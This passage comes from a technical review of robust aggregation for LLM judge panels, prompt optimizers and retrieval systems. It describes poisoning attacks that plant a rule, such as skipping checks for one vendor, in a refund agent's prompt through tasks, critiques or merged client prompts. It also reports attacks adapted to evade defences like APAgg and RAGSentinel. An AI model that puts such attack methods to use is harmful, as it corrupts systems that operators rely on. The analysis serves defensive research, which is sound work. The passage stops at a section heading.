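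Machine-learning researchers adopted these estimators to protect distributed training, in which many computers, called workers, each compute a gradient from their own data and a central server averages the results. A *Byzantine* worker may send any vector and may know what the others sent. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that one such worker can control any average with fixed non-zero weights. If the n weights are equal, the worker can make the average equal any vector U by sending nU minus the sum of the other workers' vectors.

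Two colluding workers can defeat a server that tries to resist contamination by picking the submitted vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to the rest. Suppose the honest values are 6, 7 and 8, and the colluders send 1000 and 255.25. The mean of all five values is exactly 255.25. Since the mean minimises the sum of squared distances, the server picks the second colluder's value.

Blanchard and colleagues' method, Krum, is designed to tolerate up to f bad workers out of n. It sums the squared distances from each worker's vector to the n − f − 2 closest others and picks the vector with the lowest sum. The proof requires 2f + 2 < n, so tolerating two bad workers takes at least seven in total. It also requires the honest gradients to agree closely. With six bad workers out of 20, the typical error of an honest gradient must stay below about 7% of the true gradient's length.

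Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, divided the workers into k groups, averaged within each group and took the geometric median of the group averages. One bad worker can spoil its group's average, so the method needs slightly more than two groups for every bad worker. Using more groups makes the method tolerate more bad workers, but each average then uses less data, and in their analysis the final error grows with the square root of k.

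Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, applied the median and the trimmed mean to each coordinate of the gradient. Suppose m workers hold n data points each and a share α of the workers is bad. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of coordinates, the trimmed mean's error is of the order of

α/√n + 1/√(nm)

which is the best any method can achieve on the class of problems they studied. More workers shrink the second term but not the first. The trimmed mean also has to discard at least a share α from each end, so someone must know an upper limit on α in advance. The median needs no such setting.

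Their experiment comes closer to poisoned tasks than the theory does. They trained a classifier of handwritten digits on 40 workers, two of which (5%) had false reference answers, with every digit y relabelled as 9 − y. Those two workers computed their gradients correctly and sent vectors of normal size, but accuracy still fell from 88.0% to 76.8% with ordinary averaging. The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean prevented nearly all of this loss, reaching 87.2% and 86.9%.

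The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean get worse as the number of coordinates d grows. When the honest gradients satisfy only weak assumptions, *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) puts their error at √d times the best achievable. That is a factor of about 2 for a judge who gives five grades and about 32 for a vector of 1,000 numbers. Judges' grades are low-dimensional, and *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) finds that both methods still perform well in low dimensions.

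These methods work on any numbers that a program can subtract and compare, not just gradients, so they apply directly when several judges grade the same attempt. If two judges disagree about one reply, at least one is wrong, so discarding the outlier makes sense. The methods fit much less well when the numbers are scores on different tasks, because those scores can differ and all be correct. If the refund agent passes 38 of 40 tasks and fails both gift orders, the median score is 1, exactly as if it had passed all 40.

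### Panels of LLM judges

Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, applied the geometric median to panels of LLM judges, which usually report the mean. Their model is Huber's, with judges in place of data points. Judge i's vector of grades comes from

(1 − αᵢ)Pᵢ + αᵢQᵢ

where Pᵢ is the judge's normal behaviour, which averages out to the true grades y*, and Qᵢ is any faulty behaviour at all. The rate αᵢ describes how often a judge fails, and is separate from the share ε of poisoned tasks.

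Such failures occur without an adversary. A judge may produce output that the program cannot read and records as zeros. In Acharya and colleagues' data, this happened in 0.6% of cases on one benchmark and 3.4% on another, and in 33% of cases for the smallest judge on the harder benchmark. Other judges give nearly everything top marks.

The expected error of the mean is

(1/N) Σᵢ αᵢ(μᵢ − y*)

where μᵢ is the average of the faulty grades from judge i. If one judge in five fails a tenth of the time, a faulty grade 5,000 points too high shifts the panel's expected grade by 100. With ten judges, a grade 10,000 points too high has the same effect. Adding judges therefore puts no limit on the error, and Acharya and colleagues call the mean's bias unbounded on these grounds.

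They compute the geometric median by repeated weighted averaging, starting from the mean and giving each judge a weight of one over its distance from the current estimate. Its robustness follows from a geometric fact with no probability in it. If at least a share 1 − α of the judges lie within a distance r of the truth, and α is below one half, the geometric median lies within C·r of it, where

C = (1 − α)/√(1 − 2α)

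C is 1.15 with one bad judge in three and 1.34 with two in five. The bound weakens quickly as α nears one half, and C is 3.6 at α = 0.49.

The probabilistic part is much weaker for panels of realistic size. The main theorem holds with probability at least 1 − exp(−Nβ²/2), where β is a margin that must be smaller than 1/2 − α. For three independent judges, this bound cannot exceed 31%, even if none of them ever fails. With β = 0.2, a 95% guarantee takes about 150 judges. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that a version of the theorem for correlated judges gives no useful bound for three judges. That leaves developers with the geometric fact, which applies only if most of the panel is close to the truth on the reply in question.

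The experiments used grades from 13 open-weight models, with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters, on three benchmarks of graded responses. However, the averaging methods were compared mainly on four panels of three judges each. Individual grades were replaced with false ones at rates from 0% to 50%, and the root-mean-square error was measured against the reference grades.

| False grades | Geometric median compared with the mean |
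|---|---|
| None | Error at most 6.4% higher, typically 0.9% |
| All zeros, or the true grades inverted | Within about 0.3 of each other |
| Each grade set at random to the top or bottom of the scale | About 19% lower error for one panel at a 30% rate |
| Far off the scale, with wild variation | Error one to three orders of magnitude lower |

The result in the last row is the most dramatic but the least useful. On HelpSteer 2, a benchmark with grades from 0 to 4, the mean's error reached 4,951 at a 40% corruption rate. The geometric median's error was 9.2, which is still more than twice the length of the scale. In 35% of cases at that rate, at least two of the three judges are corrupted, which is past the geometric median's breakdown point. Clipping every grade to the range 0 to 4 would have kept either method's error below 4.

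The random-extremes test is more convincing because its false grades stay on the scale. The panel, with 38 billion parameters in total, had an error of 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean. A single judge with 675 billion parameters had an error of 1.55 under the same corruption. The coordinate-wise median also did worse than the geometric median. Acharya and colleagues explain why with the example of a judge who answers (0, 5) when the truth is (2.5, 2.5). Each grade is possible on its own, but together they put the judge far from everyone else, and only a method that uses whole vectors can take that distance into account.

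The advantage reverses when every judge gets a different quality wrong. Suppose the true grades for three qualities are (7, 7, 7), and a reading error turns one grade from each judge into a zero, giving (0, 7, 7), (7, 0, 7) and (7, 7, 0). The coordinate-wise median returns (7, 7, 7), but the geometric median is about 4.7 on every quality, the same as the mean, because every judge's vector contains an error. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) proved in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* that the coordinate-wise median withstands this kind of corruption in gradients as long as fewer than half the values in each coordinate are bad and the honest vectors are accurate enough. When six of 20 workers had wholly bad vectors instead, the geometric median trained a network about as well as training without faults. Developers should therefore find out whether their judges usually fail on a whole reply or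 on single grades before choosing between the two medians.

### What clipping fixes and what panels cannot

Bad judges can bias the mean without limit only if their grades can fall outside the scale. If the program clips every grade to a scale from 0 to K, m bad judges out of N can move the mean by at most mK/N. On a ten-point scale, one bad judge in five can therefore move the mean by at most two points. Pass-or-fail scores are also bounded, so two poisoned tasks among 42 can directly shift the pass rate by at most 4.8 percentage points.

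On a clipped scale, breakdown needs another definition, such as reaching the end of the scale or crossing a threshold that matters. The choice between mean and median is then less one-sided. In this table, an adversary replaces the lowest of five grades with 10s:

| Bad judges | Honest grades all 7: mean | Honest grades all 7: median | Honest grades 5 to 9: mean | Honest grades 5 to 9: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
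| 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 7.6 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 8.2 | 7 | 8.8 | 9 |
| 3 | 8.8 | 10 | 9.4 | 10 |

The median completely removes the effect of two bad judges when the honest judges agree, but it does no better than the mean when the honest judges' scores are spread out. Once bad judges are a majority, the median is worse than the mean in both cases. Clipping has no downside, so it should come first. The median or geometric median is a useful addition if the judges normally agree and failures are rare.

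All of this assumes that judges fail separately. If the errors of N judges have a correlation of γ with one another, averaging them reduces the noise only as much as

N_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)γ)

independent judges would. At γ = 0.5, five judges count as about 1.7, and 100 judges would still count as fewer than two. Acharya and colleagues report average correlations between their judges' grades of 0.49 on two benchmarks and 0.71 on the third. These figures are not quite what the formula needs, because two excellent judges would also give highly correlated grades simply by being right. A second measure comes closer. It records whether two judges are both near the reference grade on the same response, and it gives correlations of 0.45 to 0.53. By that measure, their panels of three were worth about 1.5 independent judges.

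A poisoned reference answer is the extreme case. When the agent correctly refuses a vendor task whose reference answer is "approve", five judges that compare the refusal with the reference all give it 0, so the mean, median and geometric median are also 0. All five count as honest under the model because they graded properly against the reference, but their scores center on the wrong value. Adding more judges that use the same reference would not change the result. Text in the task that imitates feedback, which Zhao and colleagues used against an optimizer, could similarly mislead every judge that reads it.

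A judge with different information helps. The shop could have one judge grade the refusal against the order records and the written refund policy, without seeing the reference answer. That judge would probably accept the refusal. Its grade would be the outlier on the panel, and a robust average would discard it, so the shop should inspect the task when the judges disagree in this way instead of averaging the disagreement out.

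A panel's grades also give the editor only a measure of how good an attempt was. Acharya and colleagues define a judgement broadly enough to include free text, but all their results concern grades on a bounded numeric scale. Robustly averaging five grades can establish that the agent deserved a 3, but the editor still reads the written critique containing the instruction to skip checks for one vendor.

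### When one batch is worse than the pool

Even where a robust average applies, an optimizer that works in small batches can exceed its breakdown point by chance. In their main experiment, Lin and colleagues used up to 20 poisoned tasks with 40 clean ones, so a third of the pool was bad. That is safely below one half. But a random batch of ten from those 60 tasks contains five or more poisoned ones with probability

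Σⱼ C(20, j)·C(40, 10 − j)/C(60, 10), summed from j = 5 to 10

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The result is 19.4%. Over 20 independently drawn batches, at least one reaches half with probability 98.7%, and at least one has an outright poisoned majority with probability 70%. A single pass through the pool in six batches is enough to produce 1.2 half-poisoned batches on average.

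The risk depends heavily on the size of the batch:

| Poisoned tasks in the pool | Batch of 4 | Batch of 10 | Batch of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 42 | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 of 50 | 17.4% | 1.8% | under 0.01% |
| 20 of 60 | 40.7% | 19.4% | 5.1% |

Each figure is the chance that at least half of one random batch is poisoned. Batches of four, the size SkillGrad used, are risky even when only a fifth of the pool is poisoned. Larger batches help, but the critic or the editor has to read more text in one call. Training only on failed tasks can raise these chances.

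The theorems for gradients do not cover this situation. Chen, Su and Xu allow the set of bad workers to change from round to round, but they assume that the number stays under the limit in every round, while random batches keep it under the limit only on average. In numeric training, one bad step is often tolerable because later gradients pull the weights back. A vendor rule that enters the agent text in one bad round is not automatically corrected this way if no clean task involves the vendor.

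Operators can prevent some of these accidents by controlling how they fill each batch. They often know which tasks came from outside, even though they cannot tell which are poisoned. If at most four tasks in every batch of ten come from outside and the other six are trustworthy, an outsider can never supply half the batch. The cap has to apply to the critiques or scores that reach the averaging step, because clean tasks that the agent already passes may drop out before then. The cap also slows learning from outside tasks, including honest ones.

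## What happens when a language model merges the critiques

Robust averages can protect the scores, but the optimizer also has to turn a batch of written critiques into one change to the agent text. Most optimizers have a language model read the critiques together and write a summary or an edit. This often works well on clean tasks, but nothing in the method limits how much a single critique can change the result.

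### What an average of critiques would be

Averaging numbers lets errors in opposite directions cancel, but critiques can't be averaged. Darshan and Divekar (2026) point out in *When Gradients Collide* that text has no counterpart to a vector's length, or to the inner product that measures how far two vectors point the same way. Numerical methods use these quantities to find and remove the part of one update that conflicts with another. These methods can't be applied to conflicting critiques, such as a request to make a rubric more specific and another to simplify it.

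Suppose nine critiques contain an instruction for the refund agent to check order numbers, and a tenth contains an instruction to skip the check for one vendor. The merging model can't average these instructions, so it has to either drop the vendor request or write it in as an exception. If it writes the exception, the agent has a reason to skip the check on all of that vendor's orders, even though only one critique in ten included it.

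### Joining, summarising and merging

The simplest aggregator joins the critiques end to end, as TextGrad does. The editor then receives the rare lessons as well as the common ones, but also every planted sentence in full.

The main alternative is to have a model summarize the critiques. In *GRAD-SUM*, Austin and Chartock (2024) had a model condense the critiques of up to five failed answers into one general paragraph, which they compared to averaging gradients over a batch. The system is now mainly of historical interest, but their reason for adding the summary still applies. When they edited the prompt from one critique at a time, details of single examples leaked into it. One prompt for general-knowledge questions mentioned the founding year of a comics publisher and the crime in one man's trial. Adding the summary raised validation scores by an average of 5%.

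A summary can therefore suppress details peculiar to one example, much as an average would, but the model determines which details count as peculiar. In the refund data, the model could reasonably drop the rare gift-order lesson and keep a planted rule that reads like general policy.

*Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (Davari, Garg and colleagues, 2026) samples several critiques and has a model combine them into one instruction, favouring consistent advice and filtering out outliers. This addresses random variation in the critiques but would help less against a poisoned task. Critiques sampled from the same batch all come from a critic whose input includes that task, so the planted advice could be what they have in common. *AgentGrad* (2026) groups critiques by meaning before merging them, on the grounds that random batches mix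 unrelated failures and give the editor no coherent direction.

Some systems merge whole prompts instead of critiques. *Can Textual Gradient Work in Federated Learning?* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced FedTextGrad, in which several organisations (the clients) each optimize a prompt on private data. They send only the prompts to a central server, which merges them and sends the result back for another round. With three clients and a small Llama model, joining the prompts gave better accuracy than summarising them on all three tasks. The gap was two percentage points on both object counting and grade-school mathematics, and 14 points on multistep arithmetic (69% against 55%).

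Joined prompts grow with the number of clients and can exceed the model's context, so a large system has to summarise them. Chen, Jin and colleagues suspected that their summaries packed too much into some sentences. They measured this with each word's surprisal, −log₂ P(word | preceding text), which is high for words to which a language model gives a low probability. Asking for a summary with more even surprisal improved accuracy on two of the three tasks. This change addresses readability, not security. They call the security methods Krum and the trimmed mean infeasible for text, but suggest that outlier detection on numerical representations of the prompts might work.

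### Textual gradients do not behave like gradients

If critiques behaved like gradients, training on wrong reference answers would make an agent worse. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this and several related predictions with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*. The tasks were expert science questions, logic puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with invented operators. Each standard run took ten steps, and each step used a batch of three questions from a training set of 30.

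| Change to the optimizer | Prediction if critiques act like gradients | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make every reference answer wrong | Accuracy falls | No significant fall in any comparison |
| Remove the reference answers | Accuracy falls | Significant fall only on the logic puzzles |
| Write the new prompt in one step, with no chain of critiques | Accuracy falls | Significant fall only on the logic puzzles |
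| Train for 100 steps on the same 30 questions | Training accuracy keeps rising | No rise after the first pass |
| Train for 100 steps on wrong answers | The agent learns the wrong answers | It did not learn them |

Both significant falls occurred in runs without an acceptance test. Melcer and colleagues ran those configurations 30 times each, which gave them about a 79% chance of detecting a large effect. They ran the configurations with an acceptance test only five times each, which gave them a 12% chance, so the failure to find a significant effect there is weak evidence that there was none. They also used only one model and one implementation, and their results varied a lot between runs.

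Their explanation is that these optimizers mostly learn general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers short, and seldom learn anything from a particular question. Wrong answers do not interfere much with such general advice.

This does not show that optimizers resist poisoned reference answers. The wrong answers in the puzzles and the arithmetic were random, so they supported no common lesson. On the science questions, the wrong answer was always the next option in the list, a pattern that a critic is unlikely to think of. The vendor tasks, by contrast, all support one short rule that a critic can easily state. Lin and colleagues' false reference answers, which an adversary designed to work together, did make agents answer wrongly.

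Melcer and colleagues also traced how one mistaken critique became a rule in the prompt. The agent had answered "unknown" throughout a batch of logic puzzles. The critic, which could not see the reference answers, wrote that all three characters in one puzzle were telling the truth, although one character's status could not be determined. The next model call produced the broader claim that such puzzles always have definite answers, and the editor added an emphatic version of it to the prompt. Averaging would have diluted the mistake, but here each call made it more general. The false rule still raised test accuracy, because "unknown" is rarely the right answer in that dataset.

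Merging can also weaken good lessons. Darshan and Divekar used TextGrad to improve a prompt for an LLM judge that grades summaries on fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency. When one call turned the critiques for all four criteria into suggested edits, the suggestions became much vaguer. Another model's average rating of how closely they focused on a single criterion fell from 9.0 to 3.7 out of 10. The editor followed the suggestions about equally well in every set-up, with ratings from 7.8 to 8.8. The experiment used honest feedback, so it does not show that an editor would accept a planted rule, but it gives no reason to expect the editor to filter out bad advice that the aggregator passes on.

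In a second test, they found the best instruction for each of the four criteria separately, then put all four into one prompt. The judge's average correlation with human ratings was 0.305 when each instruction had its own prompt. It fell to 0.220 when the instructions shared a prompt, below the 0.284 of the generic starting prompt. The correlation for consistency fell from 0.363 to 0.105, while the correlation for relevance rose. Edits that help individually can therefore do harm when combined, even without an adversary.

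Larger batches do not reliably help either, although averaging over more examples reduces gradient noise in numerical training. Ding and colleagues compared critiques from batches of 5, 10 and 100 algebra problems. With five, the critic sometimes had nothing to suggest because the agent had solved every problem. With 100, it produced long lists of changes that conflicted from round to round. In one run, the critic asked for detailed reasoning in rounds 2 and 4, then objected in round 6 that the prompt encouraged long explanations. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such conflicts occur. However, accuracy also fell beyond about ten problems per batch with Gemini models that can read over a million tokens, so the problem is not just a lack of context space.

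### Where the analogy still helps

The word "gradient" still has some use, and *Feedback Descent* (2025) defends a modest version of the analogy. If a critic notes that a drawing of a unicorn needs a better-defined horn, a small edit to the horn will probably improve the drawing, so the critique indicates a direction. The paper also states that such feedback is "not a literal gradient", can be contradictory, and lacks the convergence guarantees of gradient descent. *NLPG* (2026) keeps derivative notation for feedback that passes backwards through several model calls, but defines the symbol as a transformation of language instead of a numerical derivative.

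The analogy has also led to useful designs. Ding and colleagues borrowed momentum, which in numerical training carries information from earlier steps into the next one. Their version samples from past prompts, favouring those with high validation accuracy, and uses them to write the next prompt. It beat TextGrad by 2.2 percentage points on a question-answering benchmark and by 4 on a question-classification benchmark. The logic puzzles in Melcer and colleagues' experiment also support the analogy, because the chain of critiques beat the one-step method on them.

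These are reasons to borrow ideas and test them, but the guarantee for a trimmed mean does not carry over to critiques, because its proof uses subtraction and ordering, which are not defined for critiques. A similar guarantee for text would first require a definition of what it means for a text to break down.

### Breakdown when nothing goes to infinity

The usual definition of breakdown does not fit text, because no prompt is infinitely far from another in any useful sense. Rankings have the same problem, because two rankings of ten items can differ only by a limited amount. *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (2023) therefore uses a *breakdown function*, which gives the smallest attack budget that moves a result by at least a chosen distance δ. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) contrasts this with the *margin of victory* in an election, the smallest number of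 votes that changes the winner.

Both ideas have a counterpart for critiques. Let S be the clean tasks, T the k tasks that an adversary adds, and A(S ∪ T) the agent text that the optimizer produces from all of them. Like the margin of victory, the breakdown number for a chosen rule R concerns one specific outcome:

k_R = min { k : some T of size k gives P(A(S ∪ T) contains R) ≥ q }

The probability threshold q is necessary because language models can produce different text from the same input. The breakdown number for general damage uses the expected loss L on clean tasks:

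k_δ = min { k : some T of size k gives E[L(A(S ∪ T))] − E[L(A(S))] ≥ δ }

Dividing k by the total number of tasks turns either number into a breakdown point. A developer needs both numbers because the vendor rule could enter the refund agent's prompt without changing the agent's loss on clean tasks, none of which involve the vendor.

Attack experiments can only put an upper bound on a breakdown point. In the SkillClaw experiments on pooled sessions, two poisoned records out of 30 planted the behaviour in 21 of 25 skills. With q = 0.5, the breakdown point for that behaviour was therefore at most 2/30, or 6.7%. A better attack might have needed only one record, and ruling that out would require a proof.

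### Why one critique can be enough

An LLM that reads n critiques in one call has no guaranteed breakdown point above 1/n, which is also the breakdown point of the ordinary mean.

First, one critique can change how the model reads the others. When a program computes a median, a bad value takes up one place in the order but cannot affect how the program counts the other values. With an LLM, every word of the output can depend on everything in the input. A critique can contain claims that discredit the others, and a model that relies on those claims will give the others less weight. The developer's merging instructions are in the same input, so a critique may also change how the model applies them.

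The second premise is that an adversary who writes only a task can get suitable text into a critique. This premise is the easiest to dispute, because the critic writes the critique and may leave out what the adversary wanted it to repeat. But the critic has to read the task to explain the failure, and the attacks on skill optimizers show that planted rules can get through. A developer could block this route by making the critic choose from a short fixed list of comments. The argument would then fail, since a program could count the choices, but the critic could no longer describe a problem that isn't on the list.

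The third premise is that a guarantee must hold for every critique the adversary could cause, not just those that someone has tried. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible critiques of 100 tokens. Testing cannot cover a useful share of them, so a guarantee would have to come from the structure of the aggregator. Unlike a median, which limits the influence of each input, a standard LLM has nothing in its structure that limits the influence of a passage of text.

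The guarantee is missing, but some models may still resist every possible critique. Developers could not establish by testing that a model does. Limiting the length of critiques also would not fix the problem the way clipping fixes a mean, because ten words are enough to state a complete rule.

Using a larger model is not a dependable fix. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (2025) examined systems in which one LLM combines the answers of several others, some of them deceptive. Accuracy fell significantly whether the combining model had 8, 70 or 405 billion parameters. These models merged answers rather than critiques, but like a model that merges critiques, they had to decide which parts of a shared input to trust.

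Telling the aggregator to ignore unusual advice, as Trace2Skill does, is not guaranteed to work either, because the model may not follow the instruction. If it does, it may ignore honest advice when the inputs are supposed to differ. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) makes this point about systems whose models each read different evidence, where an honest specialist can be an outlier because it alone saw a particular fact. The gift orders can make an honest critique an outlier in the same way.

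### Typical behaviour and the worst case

Real models often ignore odd critiques. A single poisoned record in 30 reached SkillClaw's skills only 20% of the time, and SkillGrad's editor left out a planted rule in one of the weaker attacks that Lin and colleagues tried. This resistance helps against honest mistakes and careless adversaries, and developers should measure it.

But the 20% success rate is for a single attack, and an adversary can try repeatedly. If an adversary contributed one new record to each of SkillClaw's nightly updates, and each record had an independent 20% chance of succeeding, the probability of at least one success within ten nights would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. An adversary can also search for text that succeeds more often than average.

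Liao, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2026) show in *CPInj* how much that search can matter. They attacked a FedTextGrad setup with three clients, one of them malicious, and a server that summarised the three prompts. The malicious client used TextGrad to write a prompt that would cause wrong answers, survive merging and look harmless. Each run had three rounds, with four local steps per client per round. They compared this attack with CatAttack and QueryGCG, two older methods built for single conversations.

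Across three models and five benchmarks, the two older attacks reduced accuracy by an average of 4.0 and 2.9 percentage points, while CPInj reduced it by 22.5 points. A developer who had tested only the older attacks might have concluded that merging removes most planted text. All three attacks used the same number of malicious clients and differed only in the text those clients submitted. If the clients had sent numbers instead, a median would have kept the result within the range of the two honest clients' numbers.

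One malicious client in three is a large share, and Liao and colleagues call this setting a stress test. When they tried one in 15 (6.7%) on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, the attack was weaker but still reduced accuracy. More rounds of honest optimization did not reliably remove the attack's effect. With GPT-4o-mini on the same benchmark, accuracy under attack was 59% after three rounds, 21% after five and 60% after ten, compared with 75% to 77% without an attack.

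CPInj gives the adversary more access than a poisoned task would, because the malicious client writes text that the server's model reads directly, whereas a poisoned task first has to influence a critic. The experiment therefore supports the claim that one input can dominate a merge, but not that a poisoned task can produce such an input.

### Detectors and task-anchored purification

Liao and colleagues tested four existing detectors that screen each client's prompt before the merge, along with APAgg (Anchored Purification Aggregation), a defence of their own. These are the accuracies on PubMedQA, where the attack did the most damage to two of the three models:

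| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 71% | 72% | 81% |
| CPInj, no defence | 51% | 17% | 18% |
| LLM-based detector | 62% | 40% | 71% |
| DataSentinel | 64% | 43% | 57% |
| Attention Tracker | 57% | 39% | 68% |
| PromptGuard | 51% | 28% | 74% |
| APAgg | 72% | 47% | 76% |

The detectors usually improved accuracy on this benchmark but never fully restored it, and elsewhere they sometimes reduced it further. On competition mathematics with Gemini, accuracy was 82% with no attack, 44% under attack with no defence, and 27% under attack with DataSentinel. Liao and colleagues suggest that the detectors struggle because they examine each prompt on its own, and a malicious prompt that differs only slightly from the task description does not look suspicious.

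APAgg compares the clients' suggestions with the original task description, which the server supplied and no client can change. It works as follows:

1. A detector screens the clients' prompts, and the server replaces any blocked prompt with the current shared one.
2. The server merges the remaining prompts in the usual way and also compiles a short summary of what the clients suggested.
3. It takes the current shared prompt, not the new merge, as the first draft of the next shared prompt.
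4. A critic reads the draft alongside the original task description, the current shared prompt, the merge and the summary. It favours instructions that help with the task and objects to hidden aims, irrelevant behaviour and attempts to redirect the model.
5. An editor revises the draft, and the critic and editor may repeat their steps before the server sends out the result.

Starting from the current prompt keeps a client's text out unless the critic and editor add it. Averaged over all the models and benchmarks, APAgg reduced the loss of accuracy from 22.5 points to 6.1, but it failed in some cases. With GPT-4o on a set of olympiad-style problems, the attack cut accuracy from 45% to 21%, and APAgg raised it only to 22%.

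The critic and editor in APAgg are still language models that read text from the adversary, so the argument about a single input applies to them too. Liao and colleagues tested this by letting the malicious client optimize its prompt to survive purification. These are the average accuracies for GPT-4o over the five benchmarks:

| Setting | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 58.6% |
| CPInj, no defence | 41.0% |
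| CPInj against APAgg | 54.6% |
| CPInj adapted to APAgg | 47.6% |

The adapted attack undid about half of what APAgg had recovered. On PubMedQA it left accuracy at 49%, below the 51% with no defence.

Purification can also remove good lessons. When Liao and colleagues used APAgg against CatAttack on the olympiad-style problems, accuracy with GPT-4o fell from 49% to 17%, so the defence did far more harm than the attack. They think APAgg may have deleted useful advice about reasoning. A refund shop would face a related difficulty, because helpfulness is the only goal in its original prompt. A critic using that prompt as its standard would have little reason to keep the gift-order lesson or to reject a rule that makes refunds easier for one vendor. A written refund policy would be a better standard for judging lessons.

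Liao and colleagues present APAgg as a first step. The abstract of *CPInj* (ICML 2026) describes the attack as "far from fully resolved".

### Marking where a task ends

The *highlighting* defence, which Zhao and colleagues tested against fake feedback, works well against that narrow attack and needs far fewer resources. It encloses each task in tags so that the optimizer can identify a score-like line as part of the task.

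The tags cut the rise in attack success rate from 0.23 to 0.07 and halved the rate for the worst prompt, from 0.30 to 0.15. The average helpfulness score was 0.61, the same as in the run without fake feedback, so the only visible drawback was a few extra tokens. The defence probably did not remove the whole effect, since the worst prompt in the run without fake feedback had a rate of only 0.05. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it reduces these attacks without fully preventing them, and they did not test it against an adversary who knew about the tags. A program that uses this defence should at least remove any copies of its tags from the task text, so that the text cannot contain a false end marker.

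| Entry point | With the task text marked |
|---|---|
| Task text that imitates a score or other feedback | Mostly closed |
| Task text that leads the agent or critic to a planted lesson | Open |
| False reference answer | Open |
| Tampered score | Open |
| Critique or client prompt that the adversary controls | Open |

The vendor tasks in the refund example contain no fake feedback, so their false reference answers would mislead the critic just as before. Adding tags around each critique would not solve this. Tags can mark a task as data so that a model ignores any instructions in it, but the editor is supposed to act on what the critiques recommend.

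## Medians and trimming over text embeddings

Medians and trimmed means need inputs that a program can subtract and compare, so an obvious fix is to turn each critique into numbers first. A *text encoder* is a model that maps a passage to a vector of a few hundred numbers or more, called its *embedding*. Passages about similar things usually get embeddings that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity, the usual measure of this, is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If all embeddings are scaled to length one, the distance between two with cosine similarity s is √(2 − 2s), which ranges from 0 to 2.

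After embedding its ten critiques as vectors, the refund shop could trim those furthest from the centre and send the rest to the editor. It could instead send only the *medoid*, the critique with the smallest total distance to the others. It could also compute the geometric median, but that point usually doesn't match any of the critiques, so the shop would have to use it as a reference for trimming or find a way to turn it back into words.

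### Optimizers that already group critiques

Some optimizers already group critiques by meaning, though to improve accuracy. *MAPGD* (Han, Han and colleagues, 2025) has four specialised critics comment on a prompt's instructions, examples, format and style. A small encoder embeds the critiques, a clustering algorithm groups them by cosine similarity, and a language model fuses each group into one suggestion. Critics whose advice has helped before get more weight, but the weights are only included as text in the fusing model's instructions. Adding the clustering step to a version without the weights raised F1, a measure of classification accuracy, by one to five points on four benchmarks.

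*AgentGrad* uses a language model to group critiques. The suggested minimum group size cycles through five, three and one over successive rounds. The optimizer applies edits from the largest groups first, testing each edit on the tasks that produced that group's critiques and then on a validation set. Adding the grouping step to the rest of the system raised the score from 70.9 to 73.9 on a question-answering benchmark and from 92.2 to 95.2 on a privacy benchmark.

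Grouping alone is not a defence, because it does not favour honest groups over planted ones. The critiques of two vendor tasks would form a clear group. AgentGrad's procedure would first test the resulting edit on the vendor tasks themselves, whose false reference answers reward the planted rule, so only the later check on the validation set could stop it. *TextReg* (2026) comes closer to trimming, because it filters critiques by whether they recur within the batch and across rounds. This filter is meant to prevent overfitting to single examples, and an adversary who controls several tasks can make planted critiques recur.

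### RAGSentinel: filtering documents by consensus

The closest tested defences come from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up documents related to a question and gives them to a language model along with the question. An adversary who can add documents to the database can plant one that asserts a false answer. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, try to remove such documents before the model reads them. Their filter works on k retrieved documents, normally ten:

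1. A separate encoder processes the question alone and then the question with each document. The difference between the two internal states is the document's *shift*.
2. The filter keeps only the dimensions that respond strongly to at least one document, and shortens unusually long shifts.
3. It subtracts the average shift from each one. This removes what the documents share, mainly the topic, and leaves a residual vector for each document.
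4. It computes the geometric median of the residuals. Each document's score combines its cosine distance from that median with its average distance from its nearest neighbours.
5. It sets a cut-off at one to two times the score of the document in the middle of the ranking, drops everything beyond the cut-off, and keeps at most half the documents.

The accompanying theorem shows that the filter keeps exactly half the documents (rounded up), none of them poisoned, if four conditions hold: fewer than half the documents are poisoned at the start, the honest residuals lie close together, their average is not near zero, and every poisoned residual is at least a fixed cosine distance from every honest one. Quan and colleagues do not claim that every false document meets the last condition.

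The conditions are stricter than they look, because with one poisoned document in ten, no two honest residuals can be further apart than about 9% of the poisoned residual's length. Step 3 makes the residuals sum to zero, so the average of the nine honest residuals is one ninth as long as the poisoned residual and points the opposite way. The theorem requires that average to be longer than 1.25 times the largest distance between two honest residuals, which gives the 9% limit.

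The filter can work even when the theorem does not apply. In one published example about the withdrawal age for US retirement accounts, a poisoned document scored closer to the consensus than two harmless ones. The theorem's conditions rule out this ordering, but the filter still removed both poisoned documents.

Quan and colleagues tested the filter against three attacks on three question-answering datasets, using three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, with one poisoned document among the ten. Averaged over the 27 combinations, the filter cut the attack success rate from 43% to 6%, and the rate never exceeded 11%. Without an attack, the filter reduced accuracy by an average of six percentage points, and by 15 in the worst case. With two poisoned documents, the success rate stayed below 14%, but with four or more, wrong answers outnumbered correct ones.

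### PRA-RAG: decoding an average back into text

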